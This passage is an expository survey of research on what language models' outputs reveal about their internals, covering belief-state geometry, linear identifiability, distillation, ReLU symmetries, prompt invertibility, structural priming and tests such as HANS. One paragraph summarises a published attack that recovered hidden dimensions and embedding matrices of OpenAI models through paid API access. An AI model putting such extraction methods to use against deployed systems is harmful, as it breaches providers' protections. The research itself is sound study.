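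*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) interprets attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens, as building up belief states within the space of possible beliefs. According to *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), distances in this space are meaningful because two contexts with nearby belief states must lead to similar predictions.

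In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open language models that had not been trained on output from hidden Markov models. They gave each language model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they had designed for the study. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters. The final accuracy of one, Qwen3.5-9B, typically matched that of a predictor that uses only the last three to five letters, so its outputs might suggest that it uses only a short memory.

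The activations contained more information than the models' behaviour had indicated. The best probes accounted for 83 to 99 per cent of the variation in the belief states, while controls with shuffled or random belief states did extremely badly. For two of the four families of sources, the probes also recovered the belief states more accurately than is possible from the true next-token probabilities. In most cases the researchers could also use the activations to predict the next letter more accurately than the model did.

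Balcells and colleagues then changed the activations to correspond to a different belief state. The models' predictions moved towards those implied by the new belief state, but inserting a random one did not have this effect. This is evidence that the models use some of the information in the part of the activations that the probes identified. They may be using only the next-token probabilities, which are a linear function of the belief state and so change with it. The researchers left open whether the other information in the belief state affects later predictions. They had also selected sources on which the models predict well, so the results may not hold for others.

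Nobody knows the hidden source of ordinary language, so researchers can't calculate the belief states in advance. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for similar geometry in large language models, using an automatic method to group related activation patterns. Only one group had support from both predictions and interventions.

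## What output probabilities fix inside a neural network

Shai, Balcells and their colleagues had to examine activations to find belief states in transformers, but exact output probabilities already determine much about a language model's final activations. If two models give every token the same probability after every text, then under a mild condition their final activations differ only by a change of basis. The same is true of the states of two minimal linear systems with the same input-output behavior.

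### Context vectors and token vectors

A language model calculates each logit from two lists of numbers of the same length. The context vector **f** contains the final activations for the text so far. The token vector **g** is a list that the model has learned for one token in its vocabulary. The model multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products:

logit = **f**·**g** = *f*₁*g*₁ + *f*₂*g*₂ + …

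If the context vector is (1, 2) and the token vector is (3, 1), the logit is 3 + 2 = 5. A second model might have (2, 2) and (1.5, 1), which also give 3 + 2 = 5. If the first number is doubled in every context vector and halved in every token vector, the two models have the same logits.

The numbers can also be mixed. A third model could replace each context vector (*a*, *b*) with (*a* + *b*, *a* − *b*), and each token vector (*c*, *d*) with ((*c* + *d*)/2, (*c* − *d*)/2). The vectors in the example become (3, −1) and (2, 1), and the logit is 6 − 1 = 5. In general, any invertible matrix **A** can transform the context vectors if its inverse, transposed, transforms the token vectors:

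(**Af**)·(**A**⁻ᵀ**g**) = **f**·**g**.

### Linear identifiability

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that under a condition they call diversity, this is the only freedom that the probabilities leave in the context vectors. An example with three tokens shows why:

| Token | Token vector, first model | Token vector, second model |
|---|---|---|
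| tea | (3, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| milk | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| rain | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

The logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between their logits. Suppose that after some text the logit of "tea" is 3 above that of "rain", and the logit of "milk" is 1 below that of "rain". In the first model, 3*f*₁ = 3 and *f*₁ − *f*₂ = −1, so the context vector must be (1, 2). In the second model, 1.5*f*₁ = 3 and 0.5*f*₁ − *f*₂ = −1, which gives (2, 2). If another text gives differences of 6 and 1, the context vectors are (2, 1) and (4, 1). The first number in the second model's context vector is always twice that in the first model's, because each model's equations have the same coefficients for every text.

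The general proof works in the same way. If context vectors have *M* numbers, we choose *M* pairs of tokens and write the differences between their token vectors as the columns of a matrix, **L**₁ for the first model and **L**₂ for the second. Equal probabilities imply that

**L**₁ᵀ**f**₁ = **L**₂ᵀ**f**₂, and so **f**₂ = (**L**₂ᵀ)⁻¹**L**₁ᵀ**f**₁.

The matrix that converts **f**₁ into **f**₂ doesn't depend on the text. Adding the same vector to all the token vectors also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it changes every logit by the same amount, which cancels out.

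Diversity requires the differences between token vectors to point in *M* independent directions, so a model needs at least *M* + 1 tokens. If the three token vectors in the example were (3, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0), the second number in the context vector would never affect a logit, and two models could differ in that number and still have identical outputs. Large language models have enough tokens. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000, far more than the count of numbers in each of its context vectors.

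*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models that don't satisfy diversity and to pairs of models with context vectors of different lengths. It separates the part of each vector that affects the logits from the part that doesn't. For example, if context vectors vary only in their first and second numbers, and token vectors only in their first and third, then only the first number matters. Two models with the same outputs must agree on the part that matters, up to an invertible linear map.

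The theorem allows the two models to have any number of layers and completely different designs. It therefore doesn't show how a model computes its context vectors, and two networks could compute matching vectors by different procedures.

### What a change of basis preserves

A linear probe of the second model's final activations can read anything that a linear probe of the first model's can. If 4*f*₁ + *f*₂ measures how formal a text is in the first model, then 2*f*₁ + *f*₂ gives the same number in the second. When diversity holds, an observer with all the logits can test this without seeing the activations, because the context vector is a linear function of the differences between logits. A probe that reads the logits can therefore do everything that a linear probe of the final activations can.

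An invertible linear map also keeps parallel lines parallel. Researchers have found that in some models the step from the vector for "easy" to the vector for "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues proved that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties of this kind hold either in all models with the same next-token probabilities or in none of them. This explains why such models would share a linear property, but not why any of them has it.

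The distances and angles between context vectors can change even when the output probabilities don't. Suppose three texts have the context vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). The first text is closer to the second than to the third, but if we double the first number in each vector, the first text is closer to the third. Similarly, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their cosine is 0, but doubling their first numbers gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is 0.6. Schiekiera and colleagues compared activations by their cosines, so their method could produce different maps of the same nouns from two models with identical outputs.

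Output probabilities also don't determine what a single neuron represents. Suppose the first number in a context vector measures how formal a text is and the second how cheerful it is. A model that instead stores their sum and difference can give the same outputs, but neither of its numbers measures formality alone. The probabilities can show that formality is linearly readable from the final activations, but not that a single neuron represents it.

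Roeder and colleagues tested whether models that are only roughly alike also have linearly related representations. They ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2. For each pair of models, they searched for linear transformations that made the activations correlate as strongly as possible. An average correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of activations are linear transformations of each other. The last layers correlated much more strongly than three earlier ones. This agrees with the theorem, although the theorem didn't guarantee it, because the four models don't give identical probabilities.

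### The final layer of deployed models

In the example with three tokens, the logit of "tea" always equals three times the logit of "milk" plus the logit of "rain". The three logits therefore contain only two independent numbers, as many as the context vector. Likewise, a real language model has tens of thousands of logits, but they can vary in only as many independent directions as its context vector has entries. The number of entries is the model's width.

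In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) inferred internal details of OpenAI's models from their outputs, using only the access that OpenAI sold to its customers. They found that ada and babbage had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and recovered the complete matrix of token vectors for both, up to symmetries such as a change of basis. They also recovered the width of gpt-3.5-turbo. The inference worked because they knew in advance that the last step of a language model is a matrix multiplication.

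Knowing more about a model's design can narrow the possible internal representations. Many models rescale their final activations so that all context vectors lie on a sphere. Doubling the first number in each vector would stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid, so an observer who knows about the rescaling can rule out that transformation. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains that this knowledge narrows the possible changes of basis from all invertible matrices to orthogonal ones, which only rotate and reflect. Orthogonal changes preserve distances and angles, but still not the meanings of single neurons.

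The width can also be larger than the number of variables that determine the activations. If every context vector had the form (*t*, *t*², *t*³), the vectors would span three dimensions, yet a single number *t* would determine each of them. The paper notes that a narrow nonlinear layer just before the final one can cause this discrepancy, and that the shape of the recovered activations can reveal it.

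### Nearly equal probabilities

Two separately trained models never have exactly equal probabilities. Researchers usually measure how far apart two sets of probabilities are by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *p*′ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ and *p*′ᵢ are the probabilities that the two models give to token *i*. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can have a KL divergence as close to zero as we like while their context vectors are far from linearly related.

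Their construction rearranges the token vectors. Suppose a model has four tokens, whose vectors all have length ρ and point in different directions, and each context vector has length 1 and points towards the most likely token:

| | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | cat | dog | car | bus |
| Second model | cat | car | dog | bus |

When the next word should be "cat", both models have a context vector that points north. The logit is ρ for "cat", 0 for the tokens at right angles and −ρ for the opposite one. With ρ = 3, both models give "cat" a probability of 91 per cent. The probability of "dog" is 4.5 per cent in the first model and 0.2 per cent in the second, and these figures are swapped for "car". The KL divergence between the models is 0.13. With ρ = 10 it falls to 0.0005, because both models now give "cat" a probability close to 1, but the context vectors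 point in the same directions as before. No linear map can convert one model's context vectors into the other's, because it would have to send north to north and south to east, and linear maps send opposite vectors to opposite vectors.

In Nielsen and colleagues' simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as they increased the length of the token vectors from 3 to 18. The average correlation between the context vectors, after the best linear transformations, never exceeded 0.001.

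They found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers trained twice on the same photographs. In one network, the images of trucks lay between those of cars and ships, and in the other, they lay between those of cars and horses. The two networks performed about equally well, and the average correlation between their representations was 0.55. The KL divergence between their output probabilities was about 1.1, so the example shows that networks with different representations can perform about equally well, but not that they can produce nearly equal probabilities.

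The information about how the vectors are arranged lies mostly in the probabilities of unlikely tokens. In the four-token example with ρ = 10, after a text that calls for "cat", the first model would produce "dog" about once in 22,000 samples and the second about once in 485 million. An observer who sees only text, or only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, may therefore miss the difference between the two models.

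Similar outputs imply similar representations only if the measure of output similarity gives weight to these small probabilities. In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues proposed a distance that compares how the logarithms of the probabilities vary across inputs and tokens. If this distance between two models is at most ε, the dissimilarity of their representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2*M*ε, where M is the number of dimensions of the representation vectors. The bound is therefore informative only for distances below 0.25 with two dimensions, and below about 0.0007 with 768. The distance between the two image classifiers was about 1.55, so the bound doesn't limit how dissimilar their representations can be.

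A simpler measure is the distance between the logits themselves, after shifting them so that they average zero. In the four-token example this distance is ρ√2, so it grows from 4.2 to 14.1 while the KL divergence shrinks almost to nothing. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proved that

average correlation ≥ 1 − *d*² / (*M*μ),

where *d* is the logit distance and μ measures how much the logits vary in the weakest of their *M* directions. A small logit distance therefore guarantees a nearly linear relation, unless one of the directions is very weak.

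A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance only if no probability is too close to zero. If every probability is at least τ, then *d*² is at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. In a model with 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, which makes this factor at least 23 million. Even with a KL divergence of 0.001, the upper bound on *d*² would be more than 23,000.

The difference matters when developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", usually by reducing the KL divergence between their outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained some students in this way and others to match the teacher's logits:

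| | Correct labels | Correlation with teacher's representations |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data: teacher | 99.9% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Student trained on logits | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| Photographs in 100 classes: teacher | 54.0% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| Student trained on logits | 49.3% | 0.76 |

In a third experiment, with pictures of birds, a linear probe could identify attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's activations. Students trained on KL divergence were good at naming the birds, but probes of their activations identified the attributes barely more often than chance. A user who compared only the labels could not tell that this information was missing. The experiments don't show that a small KL divergence caused the information to be lost, though, because on the artificial data and the birds, students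 trained on logits also had a lower KL divergence from the teacher than students trained on KL divergence.

### Earlier layers

All these results concern the last activations, which the model converts linearly into logits. The path from earlier layers to the logits is nonlinear, so the proof for context vectors doesn't apply to those layers. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) obtains a result for earlier layers by limiting how much the rest of the network can distort distances.

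They require the part of the network after the chosen layer to be locally bi-Lipschitz. If its constant is 1 + *L*, then two nearby activations that are a distance of 1 apart must produce outputs between 1/(1 + *L*) and 1 + *L* apart. For example, if *L* = 0.1, the outputs are between 0.91 and 1.1 apart. The condition prevents the later layers from greatly magnifying a small difference or almost erasing a large one.

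Suppose two networks have the same outputs and both satisfy the condition. We can go from the first network's activations to the common outputs, and from there back to the second network's activations. Neither step changes distances much, so the whole path nearly preserves distances. A map that nearly preserves distances is close to a rigid one, which only rotates, reflects and shifts. Nelson and colleagues proved that the two sets of activations then match, up to a rigid map, with an error of at most

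ε = *c*Δ√(2*L* + *L*²),

where *c* and Δ don't depend on the model. The error is zero when *L* = 0, but the bound weakens quickly. The square root is already 0.14 when *L* = 0.01, and 0.46 when *L* = 0.1.

The condition is also demanding. Shai and colleagues' transformer kept different activations for some histories that led to the same next-token prediction. If we consider only that prediction, the later layers have to bring these activations together, which the condition restricts. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test whether a real network satisfies the condition, but they argue that common training techniques push networks towards it.

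The measurements of trained models are indirect evidence. The best linear map between two copies of the language model Pythia-160M, trained independently on the same data, had an average error of 13 per cent of the diameter of the set of activations. This comparison tests the theorem about final activations. For two image classifiers, the best rigid map had an error of 21 per cent. Only reordering the numbers and changing their signs gave errors of 22 and 38 per cent. The copies clearly have something in common, but they don't match closely enough for a researcher to treat them as interchangeable.

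Nelson and colleagues also distinguish agreement between models from agreement with the world. Two networks trained on photographs may develop the same activations up to a rotation without separating an object's size from its position. We also need assumptions about how such factors produced the data to conclude that a network has recovered them.

### The weights of ReLU networks

Many networks contain ReLU units. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two kinds of change to the weights never affect what such a network computes:

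- Reordering. Two units in the same layer can swap places if they keep their incoming and outgoing connections. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders.
- Rescaling. We can double a unit's incoming weights and constant if we halve its outgoing weights. Suppose a unit without a constant has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3. An input of 4 contributes 8 × 3 = 24 to the next layer. After the change it contributes 16 × 1.5, which is also 24. A negative input contributes 0 either way. The factor must be positive, because a negative one would switch the unit on for the wrong inputs.

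Even a complete record of outputs can therefore identify the weights only up to these two changes. Some measurements of weights are arbitrary for the same reason. One example is sharpness, which is how steeply a network's errors increase when its weights change. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that rescaling can increase a common measure of sharpness without limit and without changing the function.

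Some networks allow further weight changes that leave the outputs the same. For example, if two units switch on at exactly the same inputs and have the same incoming weights, outgoing weights of 1 and 2 have the same effect as 1.5 and 1.5. According to the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), reordering and rescaling units are the only such changes in networks with one hidden layer, unless two units switch at the same boundary.

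Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that deeper networks have at least one region of possible weights where reordering and rescaling hidden units are the only ways to change the weights without changing the function, provided that the input and every hidden layer have at least two units. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 weights and constants. Each of its three hidden units can be rescaled without changing the function, so the function can vary in at most 10 independent ways.

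The theorem guarantees that such a region exists, but a particular trained network may lie outside it. Grillo and Montúfar also found regions where the weights can vary in other ways without changing the function, even though removing any unit would change it. ReLU networks therefore differ from the finite machines of Myhill and Nerode, where having the fewest possible states determines everything except the names of the states.

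If reordering and rescaling the hidden units are the only changes to a ReLU network's weights that preserve its function, then the function determines what each unit responds to. A ReLU unit bends the function at the point where it switches on, so its boundary can leave a trace in the outputs. The output probabilities determine less about the numbers in a context vector, because a change of basis in the context vectors leaves no such trace. The conclusion about hidden units applies only if we already know that the system is a ReLU network with particular layers, since another kind of network could compute the same function with different units. Most language models are transformers, and researchers have only begun to classify the changes to a transformer's weights that preserve its function.

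### Activations that determine the prompt

In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely give a transformer different final activations. The activations therefore determine the prompt, but an observer can't learn from the theorem what the activations are like.

The proof treats the activations as smooth functions of the weights. For any two prompts, the weights that give both the same activations form a set with zero volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has zero area. Randomly chosen initial weights have zero probability of being in that set, and ordinary training almost surely doesn't move them into it. Nikolaou and colleagues also made billions of comparisons between prompts in six language models and found no two prompts with the same activations.

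The theorem assumes exact real numbers and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. It can't hold for every prompt on a computer, because computers have limited precision. GPT-2's smallest version has 768 final activations, which together can take about 10³⁷⁰⁰ values if each is stored in 16 bits. There are about 10⁴⁸⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,024 tokens, so some of them must share their activations, although nobody is likely to come across such a pair.

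Different prompts lead to different activations, so a transformer's final state distinguishes far more histories than a minimal machine needs to. It resembles the machine that stores the whole string of *a*'s and *b*'s. Prompts of 50 and 53 *a*'s would give different activations even if the model never counted the *a*'s, because even a difference too small to affect any likely output satisfies the theorem.

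## Experiments that use priming and generalisation

The theorems about output probabilities assume a complete and exact record of a model's outputs. An experimenter has only a limited number of trials, so it matters which inputs they choose. The useful ones are those for which rival hypotheses about the system's insides predict different outputs. Suppose that hypothesis A gives some answer a probability of 90 per cent, and hypothesis B gives it 30 per cent. Bayes' rule shows how far the answer should change the odds:

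new odds of A against B = old odds × P(answer | A) / P(answer | B).

If hypothesis A gives an answer a probability of 90 per cent and hypothesis B gives it 30 per cent, the odds in favour of A triple when the system gives that answer and fall to a seventh when it gives a different one. If both hypotheses give the answer a probability of 90 per cent, the odds stay the same however often the experimenter repeats the trial. The same is true of every input when the two hypotheses describe behaviourally equivalent systems.

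Experiments that slow one stage of processing at a time follow the same logic with response times. Priming and generalisation apply it to sentences.

### Structural priming in people

People tend to reuse the structure of a sentence they have just heard or read, even when the new sentence differs in words and topic. Psychologists call this structural priming. The earlier sentence is the prime and the later one is the target. In a 1986 experiment, Kathryn Bock asked people to repeat a sentence and then describe an unrelated picture. They were more likely to say "The church is being struck by lightning" after repeating a passive sentence, such as "The referee was punched by one of the fans", than after repeating its active version.

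Branigan and Pickering (2017), in *An experimental approach to linguistic representation*, argued that priming reveals how people represent sentences better than judgements of acceptability do. They had several complaints about judgements:

- People may reject a sentence because it is ungrammatical, because it is unusual or because it is hard to process. Many reject "The horse raced past the barn fell", which most theorists consider grammatical.
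- Judgements establish only which strings belong to the language, so they can't distinguish weakly equivalent grammars.
- The tests that linguists add to find phrases often disagree.
- Decades of judgements have not produced agreement. Some theories assign a sentence many more branching points than it has words, and others assign it a much flatter tree.

Their alternative rests on one principle. If processing sentence B affects sentence A more than processing sentence C does, then the representation of A is more like that of B than that of C. Much of their evidence concerns two ways of describing a transfer. "The girl is handing a paintbrush to the man" has the prepositional structure, and "The girl is handing the man a paintbrush" has the double-object structure. Each way of explaining priming without syntax predicts a result that experimenters can check:

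| What people might be repeating | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The word "to" | A prime with "for": "The secretary baked the cake for her boss" | It still favours "handing a paintbrush to the man" |
| The rhythm | "Susan brought a book to study", which has the same rhythm as "Susan brought a book to Stella" | Only the sentence about Stella primes the prepositional structure |
| The kind of event | Passives about ignoring someone and passives about licking someone | Each kind primes the other |
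| The meaning | Two Dutch word orders that mean the same ("was blocked" and "blocked was") | People repeat the order they have just met |

Together, these results make a good case that people represent something more abstract than words, rhythm or meaning. But priming shows which sentences share a structure, and this may not determine what the structure is. Suppose one grammar divides every prepositional sentence into "handing a paintbrush" and "to the man", while another leaves "handing", "a paintbrush" and "to the man" as three equal parts. Under either grammar, all prepositional sentences share a structure, so both grammars predict that these sentences prime one another. To choose between the grammars, an experimenter needs a third kind of sentence that resembles prepositional sentences under one grammar but not the other.

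### Disputes about what priming measures

Martin, Huettig and Nieuwland (2017) argued in their commentary *Can structural priming answer the important questions about language?* that priming does not let us observe representations directly. They said it depends on memory for earlier sentences, which may differ from what people use while they speak or listen. A listener might, for example, build a detailed tree to understand a sentence but afterwards remember only that the recipient came last. That memory could prime the prepositional structure, and a psychologist would then underestimate how much structure the listener had built.

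This objection threatens one of Branigan and Pickering's main conclusions, that people represent syntax at a single, shallow level. They anticipated a similar objection and replied that anyone who proposes further levels must supply evidence for them. That is a reasonable rule for choosing a theory, but, as with minimal machines, it is not evidence that the smaller description is true.

Branigan and Pickering also wrote that it is hard to see how an explanation of priming could depend on assumptions about processing. Anderson's argument about imagery suggests one way it could. A speaker who has just planned a sentence with the recipient last might find it easier to repeat the same planning steps, whatever code those steps operate on. The best reply is that hearing a sentence primes speech about as strongly as saying one does, although listening and speaking involve different steps.

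Other commentators accepted the method but disagreed about the results. Ziegler, Snedeker and Wittenberg (2017), in *Priming is swell, but it's far from simple*, found the effects more confusing and diverse than Branigan and Pickering's theory suggests. Lester, Du Bois and colleagues (2017) agreed that priming should replace judgements, but thought that evidence from large collections of text casts doubt on the claim that syntax is independent of particular words. Koring and Reuland, in *What structural priming can and cannot reveal*, reinterpreted the same experiments and revised the conclusions. So priming has not yet ended the disagreements that Branigan and Pickering blamed on acceptability judgements. Hagoort (2017), in *Don't forget the neurobiology*, also considered judgements inadequate, but wanted evidence from the brain as well as from behaviour.

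### Priming language models by further training

In *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) adapted the method to 75 LSTM language models, which read one word at a time and carry a memory forward. They primed each model by training it a little further on 20 sentences of one type, then measured how much this lowered the surprisal (the negative logarithm of a probability) of 50 new sentences.

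The experiment used seven types of sentence. Five contained a relative clause, as in "The song that the child liked won the prize", and two joined verb phrases with "and", as in "The child liked the song and won the prize". For every type, further training on sentences of that type lowered surprisal more for new sentences of the same type than for sentences of other types. Sentences with different kinds of relative clause also primed one another more than they primed sentences with "and".

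Shared words could explain this, because sentences of one type tend to contain the same function words, such as "that", "was" and "by". Prasad and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with networks whose only training was the 20 sentences, to measure how much similarity the shared words produce without previously learned grammar. For narrow classes, such as a single type of relative clause, the networks with prior training separated members from non-members more sharply than those without it. For the class of all relative clauses, the networks with prior training did no better. Even a network without prior training could separate that class, apparently because every sentence outside it contained "and".

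Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, tested two more explanations that don't involve syntax. In one test they replaced the LSTMs with n-gram models, which predict each word from at most the three words before it and so can't represent phrases. In the other they kept the trained LSTMs but shuffled the words in every priming sentence. In both tests, six of the seven types primed themselves more than they primed the others. The effects were smaller than in the original study, but Prasad and colleagues had not specified how large an effect would count as evidence of syntax.

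The n-gram result is damaging because a model without syntax produced the pattern that was supposed to reveal syntax. The result with shuffled words shows only that the LSTMs can respond to similarities between words. They may also have learned syntax during their original training. Similarities between words remain even when no noun or verb is repeated, because the sentences have to make sense, and verbs that make sense in the same type of sentence tend to be similar in other ways.

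### Removing the shared words

Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, left the models' weights unchanged and simply placed the prime before the target. They measured the priming effect for a structure X by comparing a prime with that structure to a prime with the same content but the alternative structure Y:

priming effect = log P(target X | prime X) − log P(target X | prime Y).

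If a matching prime doubles the probability of the target, the effect is log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers built about 1.3 million sentence pairs from templates. In the strictest set of sentences about transfers, the prime and target shared no words, not even "a" or "to". For example, the prime "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney" preceded the target "The professor sent the tea to the band".

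A positive effect for one structure isn't enough, because a prime may make every target more likely. In one small model trained on dialogue, a passive prime raised the probability of active targets more than an active prime did. Sinclair and colleagues therefore looked for positive effects on both structures in each pair. Only the two largest versions of GPT-2 showed positive effects for both the active and passive pair and the prepositional and double-object pair. In GPT-2 large, the matching prime gave the target a higher probability in 60.5 per cent of cases for actives, 81.0 per cent for passives, 65.4 per cent for prepositional sentences and 72.1 per cent for double-object sentences. A prime with no influence would do so about half the time.

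Another experiment gave GPT-2 large nonsensical primes, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate". People still show priming after sentences like this. In the model, the priming effect became negative for actives and prepositional sentences and shrank for the other two structures, so the model's use of structure depended partly on whether the sentence made sense.

The researchers also tested whether GPT-2 large represents a sentence as a sequence of parts of speech (article, noun, verb and so on) or as a smaller number of phrases. "The physician" and "a lady with a red bag" are different sequences of parts of speech, but both are noun phrases. When the researchers lengthened one noun phrase in the prime, the target or both, the priming effect often shrank but stayed positive. This favours phrases over the explanation that priming requires the whole sequence to match. But they lengthened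 at most one noun phrase per sentence, so priming could still come from shorter sequences of parts of speech that matched in the rest of the sentence.

### Priming in larger models

Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, repeated the transfer experiment with larger models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. Only 26 to 38 per cent of items showed priming in both directions when the prime and target shared no words. The stronger the priming for one structure, the weaker it tended to be for the other, with correlations from −0.72 to −0.77.

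Part of this correlation comes from the way the researchers measured priming. "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" both begin with "The girl gave the". If a prepositional prime makes those four words more likely, it raises the priming effect for the first sentence and lowers it for the second by the same amount. Jumelet and colleagues therefore measured the effect again from the fifth word onwards. In the chat version of Llama 2, the correlation weakened from −0.76 to −0.52.

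Shared words were the strongest predictor of priming, and they made it more balanced between the two structures. Repeating a preposition had a large effect, whereas Bock had found that priming in people didn't require the prime to contain "to". A model can therefore show priming as people do and still depend on cues that people don't need. Together, the measured factors accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the strength of priming.

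Less expected primes had larger effects, as they do in people. Psychologists have attributed this to learning from error, in which a surprising sentence changes a person's expectations more than a predictable one. But the models' weights didn't change between the prime and the target, so they can't have learned in that way. Jumelet and colleagues suggest that the models picked up the pattern from text that people had written. The models' activations may also do something equivalent to learning from error.

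Priming across languages is a stricter test, because a prime in one language and a target in another usually share few words. *Towards Human Cognition* (2025) reviews studies that found such priming in multilingual models. Most of this research measures the probability of a sentence that the experimenter chose. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) instead studies sentences that the models write themselves, comparing completions after a matching prime with completions after the alternative structure and after no prime.

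### Questions that two rules explain equally well

In a generalisation experiment, researchers train a system on examples that fit two rules equally well and then test it on examples where the rules give different results. English questions are a standard case. We can turn "The dog can bark" into "Can the dog bark?" by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. In "The dog that is sleeping can bark", the first rule moves "is" and gives "Is the dog that sleeping can bark?", while the second moves "can" and correctly gives "Can the dog that is sleeping bark?"

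A system can apply the first-auxiliary rule just by finding the first auxiliary in a sequence of words, but to apply the main-auxiliary rule it has to distinguish the main clause from the clauses inside it. Linguists therefore call the first rule linear and the second hierarchical. If a system has seen no questions for which the rules give different results, the rule it follows reveals an inductive bias, a tendency to generalise in one way when the data allow several.

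*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) used two such tasks to compare several kinds of network that read one sentence and write another. The first task was to form questions, and the second was to change the tense of a verb, which in English can require working out whether the verb should be singular or plural. A network that follows the hierarchical rule changes "The dogs near the cat slept" to "The dogs near the cat sleep", where the verb agrees with "dogs". One that follows a linear rule might write "sleeps", to agree with "cat", the nearest noun.

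Every design feature that McCoy and colleagues varied affected how the networks generalised, including features with no obvious connection to hierarchy. LSTMs and GRUs, two similar designs for reading one word at a time, had qualitatively different biases. Only a network built to process sentences as trees had a consistent hierarchical bias across both tasks. The training examples therefore didn't determine which rule a network would adopt.

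A network's random initial weights can also influence the rule it adopts. Researchers therefore need to train several networks of each design to separate the effect of the design from that of the initial weights. *How to Plant Trees in Language Models* (2023) continued this research by examining the effects of training data as well as architecture.

### Rules that nobody has listed

A network that answers "Can the dog that is sleeping bark?" has not followed the first-auxiliary rule, but it need not have found the main clause. It could have moved the last auxiliary, or the first auxiliary that doesn't come directly after "that". The table gives the word that each rule would move:

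| Sentence | Main | First | Last | First not directly after "that" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog can bark. | can | can | can | can |
| The dog that is sleeping can bark. | can | is | can | can |
| The dog can see the cat that is sleeping. | can | can | is | can |
| The dog that the cat can see will bark. | will | can | will | can |

The second sentence separates the first-auxiliary rule from the main-auxiliary rule, but a network could follow either of the other two rules and still pass. The third sentence excludes moving the last auxiliary, and the fourth excludes checking only whether "that" comes directly before the auxiliary. A more complicated rule could pass all four tests without using clauses, and we would need another sentence to exclude it.

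A test like this eliminates only the rival explanations that someone has written down. Prasad and colleagues tested for shared function words, but other explanations went untested until Kodner and Gupta proposed and tested them. Passing many varied tests is still good evidence, because a rule that ignores clauses usually needs a new exception for each test. This evidence supports the claim that the system computes the right function over a stated range of sentences more strongly than the claim that it builds a tree to do so.

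### HANS

A system can also score highly on a test by following a rival rule. In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that systems were doing well by relying on three shortcuts. The first is to assume that a sentence entails any sentence made from its words. The second assumes this only for an unbroken stretch of its words, and the third only for a complete phrase or clause within it.

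The shortcuts often give the right answer. For example, "The nurse and the pilot laughed" does entail "The pilot laughed". McCoy and colleagues built a set of examples called HANS in which the shortcuts fail. The three illustrations below show how such examples can also distinguish between the shortcuts. In each, the first sentence does not entail the second.

| Pair of sentences | Any words | Unbroken stretch | Complete phrase |
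|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse was thanked by the pilot. / The nurse thanked the pilot. | wrong | right | right |
| The nurse beside the pilot laughed. / The pilot laughed. | wrong | wrong | right |
| If the nurse left, the pilot stayed. / The nurse left. | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The researchers tested models trained on MNLI, a large collection of inference problems. One was BERT, a language model that was then among the best at this task. All of them did very badly on HANS, and McCoy and colleagues concluded that the models had adopted such shortcuts. These low scores are stronger evidence than low scores on merely difficult problems would be, because the researchers had predicted which problems the models would get wrong. But other rules could cause the same errors. For instance, a model might answer "entails" whenever a high proportion of the second sentence's words appear in the first.

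BERT dates from 2018, so its failure is not evidence that current models use these shortcuts. A high score from a current model would not prove that it avoids them either, because HANS has been public since 2019 and its examples may have been in the model's training data. New sentences constructed in the same way would be a better test, as long as they also cover shortcuts that HANS doesn't test.

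### Subject–verb agreement and the number units

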